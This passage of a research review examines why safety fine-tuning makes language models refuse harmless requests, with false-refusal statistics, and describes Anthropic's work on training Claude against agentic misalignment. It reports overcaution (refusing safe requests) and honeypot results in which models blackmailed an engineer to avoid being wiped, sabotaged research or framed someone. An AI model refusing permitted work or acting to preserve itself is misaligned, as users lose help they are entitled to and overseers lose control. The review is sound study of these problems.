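More safety data tends to cause more false refusals. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones. With 2,000, their 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave overcautious replies to more than half of 50 safe test questions. *Llama 2* (2023), the technical report on an early family of chat models, describes the same trend. Even with all of the safety data, however, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on a set of borderline requests, which are safe but look unsafe. XSTest and OKTest consist entirely of requests like these, so their scores are weak evidence of how often typical users would meet a false refusal.

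When Kim and Kim increased their safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples, Llama's pooled compliance with the harmless requests fell from 0.46 to 0.18 with statements alone and from 0.40 to 0.34 with statements and rationales together. With rationales alone, it barely changed, going from 0.65 to 0.66. The other three models' compliance fell by 9 to 15 points when they trained on rationales alone, but they still complied with more harmless requests than any version trained with statements did.

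The number of ordinary examples stayed at 1,024 throughout, so the share of refusals in the training data rose from a fifth to two-thirds. Some of the added caution may come from this shift, which a developer could avoid by adding ordinary examples in proportion to the refusals.

### Which words set off a refusal

If a fixed statement teaches a model to react to single words, attaching the statement to one word should cause false refusals for that word in particular. Kim and Kim tested this with "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They used the same 256 harmful requests each time but added the refusal statement only to the roughly 51 replies whose requests contained one chosen word. All other replies had the rationale alone. They then asked 50 harmless questions for each word. These are the results for Llama:

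| Word in the question | No statements | Statement tied to this word | Statement tied to another word (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Kill | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Money | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Steal | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Shoot | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

For four of the words, compliance fell only when the statement was tied to that word. This is the best evidence that models connect the statement with particular vocabulary, because only the placement of the statement changes while the requests and rationales stay the same. But the effects are modest. The drop for "kill" is three questions out of 50.

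"Money" is an exception, because compliance on questions about it fell from 0.60 to 0.42 whichever of the other four words the refusal statement was tied to. Tying the statement to "money" itself lowered compliance by only another six points. In Gemma, compliance on money questions was 0.32 whether the statement was tied to "money" or to "kill". Qwen's compliance on "steal" questions also fell in three of the four runs that tied the statement to another word. Averaged over the five words, compliance fell by 14 to 20 points for the word tied to the statement and by 3 to 9 points for the others. Some of a refusal statement's effect evidently spreads to requests that don't involve the word it is tied to.

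Kim and Kim also measured the entropy of the first token in each reply, where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$:

$$H_1 = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

On harmful requests, Llama's average entropy was 0.04 after training with both parts and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. At 0.04, the model was almost certain how to begin. That is nearly inevitable when every refusal in the training data starts with an apology, so it isn't evidence of a shortcut. The figures for the safe XSTest requests are more informative. They were 0.25 and 0.84, compared with 0.62 and 0.76 for ordinary instructions. Training with both parts therefore made the model much more certain how to begin its replies to safe requests that look harmful than its replies to ordinary instructions. But average entropy doesn't show whether the likely first word belonged to an apology.

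To find out which words in a request mattered, they replaced the embedding of one token at a time with that of a blank space and measured how much the first-token entropy changed. They sorted the influential words by hand for 79 XSTest requests. In the rationale-only model, these words were meaningful parts of the request in 78 cases. In the model trained with both parts, they were meaningful in 7 cases, risky-looking in 48 and uninformative in the other 24. The results for 74 OKTest requests were similar.

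This difference is very large, but part of it may only reflect whether each model refuses or answers. In a question about blowing up a balloon, removing "blow up" is likely to change the first word of the response if the model is about to refuse, while removing "balloon" may matter more if it is about to answer. Comparing the models only on requests that both answered would show whether they also process a request differently when they respond in the same way.

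A developer can also try to counteract these words after training. Self-CD, a method from Shi and colleagues, estimates the effect of alarming words on a model's output probabilities and corrects for it as the model writes. On the Llama model trained with both parts, Self-CD raised XSTest compliance from 0.39 to 0.50, about a third of the gain from deleting the statements. Combining it with rationales that named the requested act gave compliance of 0.86 on XSTest and 0.80 on OKTest, but compliance with harmful requests rose to 0.08 and 0.09.

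### How large the effect really is

The grading rules may exaggerate the gap. Kim and Kim count a reply to a harmless request as a refusal if it contains any apology, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it goes on to help. One reply they count as a refusal apologizes that an AI can't physically shoot a goal in football, then gives tips on shooting. Models trained to apologize will produce more replies like this, some of which a user would find adequate.

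Under a more lenient rule, the rationale-only Llama's score rose from 0.71 to 0.81 on XSTest and from 0.60 to 0.75 on OKTest. Kim and Kim don't give lenient scores for the models trained with statements, so the gap under that rule is unknown. Their strict grader agreed well with human graders, but they checked this on replies from the rationale-only model, which seldom apologizes. Grading with GPT-5.1 gave almost the same gap on XSTest, 0.38 compared with 0.70, but used the same rules.

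Rewriting the training examples may have changed more than whether they contain a refusal. One request asks what happens if you put a fork in the microwave. The rationale answers the question by warning of sparks, burns and fire. The version that opens with a refusal statement declines to give instructions for microwaving a fork, which the request didn't ask for. The statement turns a helpful answer into a false refusal, and training on it teaches the model to refuse a harmless question.

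The rewriting instructions could easily produce such cases, because they required a refusal statement even where the original reply had none. Of the 256 original replies sampled, 34 lacked the usual refusal and explanation, but it is unclear how many of the final examples resemble the one about the fork. The instructions for the statement-only version also required the strongest and most generic refusal in each reply, which would make those statements more uniform than the originals. Retraining without the examples that refuse harmless questions would show how much they contribute.

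Kim and Kim describe the effects on general ability as negligible, but some scores changed by several points. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen scored 76.1 percent after training with both parts and 69.2 percent with rationales alone. Llama's MMLU score fell from 52.3 to 46.5 percent. Other scores rose, Mistral's by four points on MMLU and Gemma's by six on GSM8K. Since the changes go in both directions, they look more like variation between training runs than harm from deleting the statements, but only repeated runs could confirm this.

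Such variation can be large. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when chat models were fine-tuned three times on the same data with different random seeds, their compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. The fine-tuning was of a different kind, but this result is a reason not to read much into gaps of a few points, including the small rises in harmful compliance. The main finding is much more secure, because deleting the statement raised compliance by about 20 points or more in eight models.

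It is less clear how much a developer of a finished assistant would gain. Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 85 percent of the requests in XSTest and 82 percent of those in OKTest, more than any version Kim and Kim fine-tuned from the same base model. It complied with only 7 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 4 percent of those in MaliciousInstruct. Other released models were less safe. Mistral's chat version, for example, complied with 96 percent of the XSTest requests but also with 69 percent of the harmful ones in AdvBench.

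Meta's training data may explain Llama's result. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a guideline for the tone of refusals, but also a collection of "borderline prompts", harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful replies. Kim and Kim's ordinary examples are a random sample of general instructions and probably include few such requests. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that a lack of such requests was one reason for their models' false refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) likewise attributes false refusals to cues in the harmful requests.

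Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data can greatly reduce false refusals. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of models trained to refuse requests on chosen topics, adding them cut false refusals near the boundary from 33 to 4 percent, while correct refusals fell from 92 to 88 percent. If "kill" often appears in requests that get a helpful answer, the word no longer predicts an apology, and the wording of the refusal may matter much less. Kim and Kim could test this by adding borderline prompts to their training set and deleting the refusal statements again.

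## The case that the wording of harmful requests causes false refusals

Kim and Kim kept the harmful requests fixed and changed the replies. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, by Zhiyu Xue and colleagues, looks for the cause of false refusals in the requests instead. Most harmful requests contain a lot of harmless language, and safety training pairs all of it with a refusal. One of the paper's examples asks for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but a model that learns to refuse this request may also learn to refuse "create a video" and "Can you help me". The training data can correct this mistake only if some harmless examples contain such phrases.

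### From a harmful request to its trigger

Xue and colleagues define a *refusal trigger* as the language left in a harmful training request after removing everything that signals harmful intent. To extract it, they have GPT-4o list the harmless events in the request and write a harmless version that keeps all of them and changes as little else as possible. They then send this version to GPT-4o as a request, and repeat the extraction if GPT-4o doesn't answer it helpfully.

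One harmful request is for the steps to break into an office filing cabinet and steal confidential papers. The trigger GPT-4o extracted from it is a complete request rather than a phrase. It is for the steps to open the cabinet and collect documents "legally and securely", and GPT-4o added those reassuring words. A model that refuses the trigger could be reacting to the mention of the cabinet, the mention of documents or the opening "Explain the steps to", and the extraction doesn't show which.

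### Three steps away from the trigger

GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger at three levels. Level 1 keeps every entity, event and action but may use different words, such as "Describe the procedure" for "Explain the steps". Level 2 may drop one element, in this example the word "legally". Level 3 may drop several, as in "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

Xue and colleagues tested two models on these requests. One was an "uncensored" Llama 3, a version that refuses very little. The other was the Llama 2 chat model, which they trained on *prefilled* refusals. These begin with a short affirmative opening, so the model learns to refuse even after it has started to comply. The training loss was

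$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{help}}$$

where the first term covers refusals of harmful requests and the second covers helpful replies to harmless ones. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 leaves only refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmless requests that each model refused.

| Request | Llama 3: before training | Llama 3: α = 1 | Llama 3: α = 0.2 | Llama 2: before training | Llama 2: α = 1 | Llama 2: α = 0.2 |
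|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 4 | 100 | 71 | 22 | 95 | 67 |
| Level 1: new words | 3 | 100 | 71 | 17 | 94 | 66 |
| Level 2: one element dropped | 3 | 100 | 64 | 15 | 92 | 62 |
| Level 3: several dropped | 2 | 96 | 45 | 3 | 62 | 32 |

Paraphrasing alone made almost no difference. The refusals were more closely related to the things and actions a request mentions than to its exact phrasing. But the Level 1 example keeps "filing cabinet", "retrieve" and "documents", so the model could still be reacting to individual words.

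The refusal rate drops at Level 3 partly because Llama 2 was less likely to refuse those requests to begin with. Before this training, it refused 22 percent of the original triggers but only 3 percent of the Level 3 versions. At $\alpha = 0.2$, training raised the refusal rate by 45 percentage points for the original triggers, 50 for Level 1, 47 for Level 2 and 29 for Level 3. For Llama 2, then, distance from the original triggers had no clear effect until several elements had been removed.

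The triggers also came from the harmful requests the models had trained on, where any association should be strongest. To test whether the association extends beyond those requests, Xue and colleagues used Koala, a collection of ordinary user requests. In Llama 2's activations, the Koala requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered were. But this model, trained with $\alpha = 1$, also refused 95 percent of the triggers. Activations at the end of a request probably reflect the coming reply, so any two requests that a model is about to refuse may have similar activations there.

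Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a measure that is less open to this objection in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. They estimated how much training on one request changes the start of the model's reply to another. This carry-over between harmful requests and harmless look-alikes was high and stayed fairly stable throughout safety training. They conclude that models learn to treat the two kinds of request as similar during their original training, before they see any refusals. The estimate used only 25 requests of each kind.

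### 248 matched requests against 22,000 ordinary ones

If the harmful requests lack harmless counterparts, the obvious remedy is to add some. Xue and colleagues used 248 requests built from the triggers, each with a helpful reply, as their entire set of harmless examples. They compared this set with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They also tried both sets with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a fixed rule rewards the acceptable ones.

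The table averages the published percentages over five sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones. A reply counts as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "Sorry, I cannot".

| Model and training | Harmless refused: before | Harmless refused: Alpaca | Harmless refused: matched | Harmful not refused: before | Harmful not refused: Alpaca | Harmful not refused: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
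| Llama 3, imitation | 7 | 90 | 29 | 83 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5, imitation | 4 | 67 | 28 | 86 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Llama 2, prefilled refusals | 14 | 57 | 22 | 49 | 7 | 12 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 7 | 35 | 16 | 83 | 3 | 13 |

The matched requests greatly reduced false refusals but lowered safety by 3 to 11 points. Every average false refusal rate in the table is still higher than before safety training, although Xue and colleagues write that false refusals fell below that level. On the hard part of OR-Bench, a large set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the models trained with matched requests still refused between 52 and 59 percent.

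The Alpaca runs are also a suspiciously weak baseline. After imitation training with Alpaca, Xue and colleagues' Llama 3 model refused 96 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, which have little in common with harmful requests. Kim and Kim's Llama model solved 57 percent of the GSM8K problems after training on apologies and only 1,024 Alpaca examples. Something besides triggers must have made Xue and colleagues' model refuse so widely, so the matched set's advantage over Alpaca also includes the benefit of avoiding that other cause.

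A comparison within the matched data is more convincing, and it suggests that close matching matters a great deal. Llama 3 refused 21 percent of the Koala requests when the harmless examples were built from the original triggers. It refused 55 percent with Level 2 versions and 60 percent with Level 3 versions, the latter about the same as with Alpaca. On one test, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse fell from 8 percent with the original triggers to 3 percent with Level 2 and 4 percent with Level 3. Xue and colleagues don't report a run with Level 1 versions, which would show whether the harmless examples must share the harmful requests' words or only their content.

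Surprisingly, close matches helped with ordinary requests like those in Koala, possibly because a model can tell Alpaca instructions from harmful requests by many features, including topic and style. When each harmful request has a similar harmless one, harmful intent is one of the few differences left to learn.

Other experiments found narrower benefits. *Safety for Whom?* trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation. In one of its pairs, the harmless request is to explain what part the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one is to write a text condemning the force as malicious. Training on refusals alone raised false refusals on XSTest from 2 to 74 percent. In a later comparison, where the training data already included general harmless examples, adding 5,000 matched political requests cut false refusals on new political pairs from 53 to 5 percent, but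 the rate on XSTest stayed at 13 percent. In a second model, the rate fell from 82 to 29 percent on the pairs and barely changed on XSTest.

Safe look-alikes that don't match the harmful training requests may reduce false refusals even less. Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 safe questions to 21,000 other training examples. Compliance on those same questions rose only from 73 to 75 percent in one model, from 66 to 74 in another and from 79 to 84 in a third. But the questions made up about one percent of the data, whereas Xue and colleagues' matched requests made up all of the harmless data, so the difference in results could come from the share of look-alikes as well as the matching.

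### A suspicion from 2023

Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in August 2023 and called false refusals "exaggerated safety". XSTest's safe questions come in ten kinds, including questions that use figures of speech and questions about violence in video games. A month later, Bianchi and colleagues, an overlapping team, used an early version to test their overcautious models. They suspected that these models had been trained on too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

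Bianchi and colleagues also found that the form of harmful training requests affects how often models refuse when developers want them to. They trained some models on questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and others on the same requests rewritten as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions than the models trained on instructions did.

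*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) later tested the suspicion about missing counterparts directly. It reported that models trained only on the harmful parts of its dataset showed exaggerated safety, while a model trained on the full dataset, which includes harmless requests, did not. Harmless look-alikes have since become a standard part of safety training data. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) released about 15,000 of them with replies for training, and OR-Bench supplies a tenth of the harmless prompts in the training mix described in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026).

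The tests have become harder too. On average, the same group of models refused 12 percent of XSTest's safe questions and 40 percent of the requests in *FalseReject*. Part of that gap exists because *FalseReject* keeps only requests that at least one model refused. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model. False refusals can also come from outside the model. Anthropic expects the separate classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5.1 to keep blocking some harmless uses, and rewording the model's own refusals would not change that.

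### How far the two diagnoses conflict

Lu and colleagues give an equation for how one training step on one request changes the first token of the reply to another. Simplified and added up over the training examples, it becomes

$$\Delta \log p(s \mid x') \approx \eta \sum_i K(x', x_i)\, g_i(s)$$

Here $x'$ is a harmless request, $s$ is the first token of an apology, and $\eta$ is the step size. $K(x', x_i)$ is how much training on request $x_i$ carries over to $x'$, and $g_i(s)$ is how strongly example $i$ pushes the model towards $s$.

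The requests determine $K$, and the replies largely determine $g$. When every refusal opens with the same apology, every harmful example raises the probability of the same token, and the effects add up. If the replies open in different ways, the effect is spread over many tokens. A matched harmless request with a helpful reply contributes a negative term because it makes other openings more likely. This term is large because the request resembles $x'$. An Alpaca instruction also contributes a negative term, but usually a small one.

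On this account, changing either the replies or the requests should reduce false refusals, and both changes did. The two diagnoses conflict only if one is taken as the whole explanation. Neither change eliminated false refusals. For example, Kim and Kim's models still refused many harmless look-alikes after training on rationales alone.

Lu and colleagues came close to changing $K$ by itself. Before ordinary safety training, they added a stage that separates the model's activations for harmful requests from those for XSTest's safe questions. They kept the same harmful requests and refusals in the safety training itself. Compliance with OR-Bench's harmless requests rose from 72 to 83 percent, from 34 to 71 and from 59 to 85 in the three models, while safety improved in the smallest model and fell by one or two points in the others. The same set of refusals can therefore cause many or few false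 refusals, depending on how similar the model's activations are for harmful and harmless requests.

The reinforcement-learning runs suggest that a model can learn false refusals without imitating a stock apology. The model wrote its own replies in these runs, yet with Alpaca as the harmless data it refused 98 percent of the hard OR-Bench requests. It refused only 7 percent of the Koala requests, compared with 57 percent after imitation training. Imitation may therefore spread refusals to ordinary requests. But the two methods differ in other ways, and a model that writes its own replies can still settle on a stock phrase.

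*Safety for Whom?* contains an incidental hint that the effect of the refusals in a training set depends on the harmless examples used with them. About a fifth of its harmful prompts did not produce a usable refusal. One version of the training set left these prompts out, and another paired them with generic refusals reused from other prompts. When the replies in the harmless examples came from an outside dataset, the XSTest refusal rate was 15 percent without the reused refusals and 25 percent with them. When Qwen had written those replies itself, the rates were 5 and 4 percent. However, the version with reused refusals also had more harmful prompts, and XSTest results in this study varied by up to 8 points between random seeds.

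### An experiment that varies both

Kim and Kim's keyword experiment, which attached the apology to chosen words, also suggests that the pairing matters. But it kept the requests fixed and had no matched harmless ones. A factorial experiment would vary the replies and the cues independently. Suppose 256 harmful requests all contain the harmless phrase "for my school newsletter". Researchers could train four models and measure how often each refuses new harmless requests that contain the phrase:

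| Where the phrase occurs in training | One fixed refusal | 256 differently worded refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Only in harmful requests | A | B |
| Equally often in harmless requests | C | D |

The phrase appears in every harmful request in all four cells, so only its value as a sign of harm changes between the rows. The interaction is

$$I = (A - B) - (C - D)$$

If the association requires both a fixed refusal and a telling cue, A should be high and the other three low. If the fixed refusal alone is enough, A and C should be high. If the cue alone is enough, A and B should be high. If the two have additive effects, A should be highest and D lowest, with $I$ close to zero.

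The number of examples, the facts in the requests and the strength of training would have to stay the same, and all four models would have to refuse genuinely harmful requests about equally well. Refusal rates should also not be close to 0 or 100 percent, because a floor or ceiling can create or hide an interaction. With 250 test requests per cell and rates near one half, chance alone gives $I$ a standard error of about 6 points, so researchers would need several training runs per cell to detect anything but a large effect.

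If both conditions are necessary, either varying the refusals or adding matched requests would be enough on its own. If the effects add up, a developer would need to do both, because each remedy alone would leave part of the problem in place.

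## The case for explaining why in constitutional training data

Adding a one-sentence explanation to each training refusal made Kim and Kim's models refuse fewer harmless requests. Based on the training of Anthropic's Claude models, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Teaching Claude Why* that a model learns good conduct better from examples that explain why an action is right than from examples that only show the action. They also argue that the examples should take many forms.

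### Tests that tempt a model to misbehave

Their main evidence comes from tests of *agentic misalignment*, in which a model working on its own can do something harmful to reach a goal. In one simulated scenario, an AI whose goal is to serve American interests has the job of reading a company's email. It learns that a man named Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the AI. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time.

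Tests like this are called *honeypots*. Most of the misalignment rates below are averages over three of them, which tempt the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues mostly worked with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or with their base models. These models had finished their original training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so that training could not have included descriptions of them.

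Kutasov and colleagues trace the failure to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The honeypots, however, give the model tools and let it act alone. The researchers think that in such unfamiliar settings the model falls back on what its pretraining text taught it to expect of an AI, and much of that came from science fiction.

One experiment that changed only the AI's name supports this. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved far more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. The model's learned good behavior was evidently tied in part to the word "Claude". But the misalignment rate was still quite high when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only some of the problem.

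### Rules that come with reasons

Claude's constitution describes the values and conduct that Anthropic wants from its models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) compare giving a model clear rules with cultivating its judgment. Clear rules make the model's behavior predictable and violations easy to spot, and they are hard for a manipulative user to get around. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. Askell and colleagues therefore generally prefer to cultivate good judgment. They keep a few absolute prohibitions and try to explain the reasons for those too.

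Part of the argument for explaining why is about side effects. Suppose a developer trains Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to, and act that way in unrelated conversations. The example is hypothetical, but the worry resembles the problem of shortcuts in refusal training. A stated reason could help the model learn the intended lesson.

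### Good behavior was not enough

Kutasov and colleagues first trained on scenarios much like the honeypots. Claude wrote tens of thousands of them, each giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Another model then removed the transcripts in which the assistant chose the unethical option. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts (30 million tokens) reduced its misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Choosing transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used to score replies worked even less well, probably because that model was bad at judging such situations.

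They then changed how Claude produced the replies. While it wrote them, its system prompt included an extra instruction about values, which they deleted before training. Let $x$ be the scenario, $v$ the values prompt and $y$ the reply. Claude samples the reply with the prompt in place,

$$y \sim p(y \mid v, x)$$

but the model being trained learns to produce it from $x$ alone, with the usual next-token loss.

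The most effective prompt instructed the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and work within society's rules. If the model found a rule unjust, it was to object openly but leave the decision to humans. Training on replies written under this prompt reduced the misalignment rate to about 3 percent.

In the published samples, the assistant rejects the unethical option both with and without the prompt. Without the prompt, an AI that assesses damaged boats spends most of its analysis on how a rival's methods threaten safety, then says in a sentence or two that it won't commit sabotage. With the prompt, an AI in a different scenario lists its ethical obligations, says it must not falsify records, and plans to object through proper channels.

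The improvement doesn't seem to come from having more data. The two training sets were almost the same size, at about 30 and 29 million tokens, and Kutasov and colleagues found similar results when they repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set. The replies could still have differed in length, because a transcript also includes the scenario.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested an instruction that encourages bad behavior, placing "stop at nothing to achieve your goals" before well-behaved replies during training. They report that training the model to behave well despite this "ruthless" instruction lowers misalignment more. Developers also request bad behavior in an inoculation prompt, but they pair it with replies that comply.

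### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the score without fixing the underlying problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a set of chats in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal but could reach it faster by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight.

In one randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any defensive measure affecting more than 10 percent of the network. Attackers exploit the delay, and the architect asks how far to raise the limit for automated responses. The assistant suggests finding out why an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. It also proposes letting software take easily reversible steps immediately while humans approve the more disruptive ones.

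Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, filtered for good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, replies written under a values prompt | 29 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
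| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice-trained model also did best on the overall misconduct score of a broader automated assessment. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5 was not. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. In *AM-Bench* (2026), an outside set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also lacked that training, behaved well and reasoned fully in 99.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 85.4 percent for Sonnet 4.5. These models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

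Kutasov and colleagues made the advice data in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into sections that different prompts could address.
2. They generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult and fairly serious problem.
3. Claude drafted the prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and rewrote it, following guidance on quality.
5. Claude wrote a reply under an added system prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
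6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to match it as closely as possible.

Leaving out step 4 raised the misalignment rate from about 1 percent to 2 percent, a difference within the error bars. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19 percent, close to the 22 percent of a model with no advice training at all. The benefit therefore depended almost entirely on revising the replies.

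This result is hard to explain because, even without step 6, Claude had written the replies under a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. A values prompt was enough to bring the rate down to 3 percent when training used the test-like scenarios, but a similar prompt left it at 19 percent when training used the advice. The advice set was much smaller and less like the test, so it may have needed better replies to have the same effect. The two prompts also differed. Comparing the replies before and after step 6 would show whether Claude added reasons, changed the advice or mainly wrote more.

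### Making the examples less alike

Without guidance, a model tends to write similar examples, as GPT-4 did when it invented the first fictional authors for TOFU. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude detailed instructions to counter this. Too many system prompts began with "You are", and some described the assistant as having abilities it plainly lacked, which led it to reject the premise instead of addressing the dilemma.

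The user messages were too tidy. In many of them, users opened with "Hi there" or introduced themselves by name, and explained the background in several orderly paragraphs. Kutasov and colleagues asked for messages that sound like something a person would type, with less context and less organization. For the documents about the constitution, they banned a list of names that Claude overused, including Chen, Martinez, Sarah and Emily.

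These working practices were not ablated separately, so no result isolates the effect of a repeated opening or name. The closest test was removing step 4, the prompt rewrite in which Claude corrected overused patterns, and this made no clear difference on the honeypots. Developers often train a chat model to imitate only the replies. A stock phrase in the prompt can then serve as a cue, but the model doesn't learn to write it.

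The published guidance on variety covers system prompts, user messages and documents, but not the openings of replies. Kim and Kim's experiments suggest that replies should be varied too. If every thoughtful answer begins by calling the problem difficult, a model could learn to associate difficult problems with that opening as well as with careful thought.

### The constitution as documents and as chats

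Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning. They used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach the constitution's reasoning more directly. They trained a base model on documents related to the constitution, then on a small set of general chats so that it could act as an assistant.

To keep the documents varied, Claude first listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and then divided them into several thousand narrower types, such as a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress. Claude drafted several documents of each type, a fresh copy of Claude reviewed and rewrote them, and a final scoring step removed those that conflicted with the constitution. The instructions called for a range of tones, including neutral and critical ones, and prohibited invented experts and other made-up facts about the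 world.

To test whether the document format mattered, the researchers converted several sets of documents into chats. Claude invented a user question for each document, and the assistant's answer was the document, lightly reworded, so the content stayed nearly the same.

For every set of documents, models trained on the documents did better than models trained on the chat version at recalling the constitution and on a test for made-up information. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim to understand the effect fully, but they suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns how to use those facts from chats. If an assistant in a training chat states facts the model has never seen, the model may learn that assistants make things up.

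This is their clearest test of form, but it measures what the model says about the constitution, not whether it commits blackmail. They link the two by showing that models with better recall also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. But the models trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve all three scores without better recall causing better behavior.

The style of the documents mattered too. The most effective ones either resembled ordinary web text or discussed the constitution freely, as a student might in a report on a country's constitution. Others described AI systems in general as following the constitution, or claimed that an AI that follows it in one respect also follows it in others. Kutasov and colleagues credit the open discussion and the variety of formats, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

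### Stories and the size of the corpus

Some of the training documents were fiction. In an early experiment, a base model was given the constitution and wrote stories about an AI that lived by it. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misalignment relative to a comparison model with the same later chat training.

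A larger experiment used about 12,000 stories in which an AI dealt well with ordinary difficulties, such as setting boundaries or staying calm in a tense conversation. The narration described the AI's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions. Adding these stories, about 30 million tokens, to the earlier documents reduced blackmail and other misconduct in honeypot tests by factors of 1.3 to 3.

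The stories fit the argument for giving reasons, because a narrator can explain why a character acts. But adding them made the training set larger, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. Training on stories with the same events but no account of the character's thinking would test whether the reasons mattered.

The document experiments needed far more text than the advice experiment. One varied corpus of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60 to 25 percent. A large corpus with more emphasis on positive stories lowered it from 65 to 19 percent. The blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, though the smaller corpora in that comparison contained a slightly different mix of documents. These experiments measured only blackmail and started from a base model with only general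 chat training, so their results aren't directly comparable with the 1 percent rate after advice training.

After document training, the model also scored differently when Kutasov and colleagues asked "what does Claude think" than when they asked "what do you think" about the same matters. They take this gap as a sign that the model had not fully adopted the character described in the documents. The gap remained after they added high-quality chats that followed the constitution, and it was present even in Claude Opus 4.5.

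### Tools that nobody needs

Developers usually follow training on documents and chats with reinforcement learning. To see whether the earlier gains would last, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution. Anthropic reports that the better-behaved versions kept their lead throughout. But the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behavior, so the result doesn't show what would happen if later training rewarded something else. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training tasks encourage cheating.

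In another experiment, the researchers varied the form of the reinforcement-learning tasks. The original tasks covered many subjects, but most consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak attempt with a short system prompt or none. They made new versions with the same user message, a longer and more varied system prompt, and descriptions of tools the model could call. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present.

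Mixing these versions with the original tasks made the honeypot scores improve faster during training. The effect was small but statistically significant. This is probably because a model trained only on plain chats can learn to be careful only there, while a model that also sees the same requests surrounded by tools learns that the format doesn't matter. However, the system prompts changed along with the tools, and some described situations in which helping might be acceptable. Separate runs with only the tools or only the new system prompts would show which change helped.

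### Reasons, rules and extra words

The central claim is that reasons matter more than actions, but none of the main comparisons changes only the reasons. In the advice data, the final rewrite could have improved the advice, tone and level of detail as well as the explanation. Anthropic's shorter account describes the replies to the test-like scenarios as rewritten to include deliberation about values, but according to the full account, Claude sampled new replies under the values prompt, and these could also differ from the originals in other ways.

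The values prompt encourages the model to think, but it also tells it to follow established norms and let humans make the final decision. The sample reply written under this prompt repeats some of these instructions almost word for word, describing the assistant as "explicitly opposed to deception" and bound by "established rules". One reason it gives for leaving the performance data alone is that unauthorized changes are grounds for termination, according to a company email. The model may therefore have learned to obey rules and defer to people without learning much about why. Such obedience would also lower its score on the honeypots.

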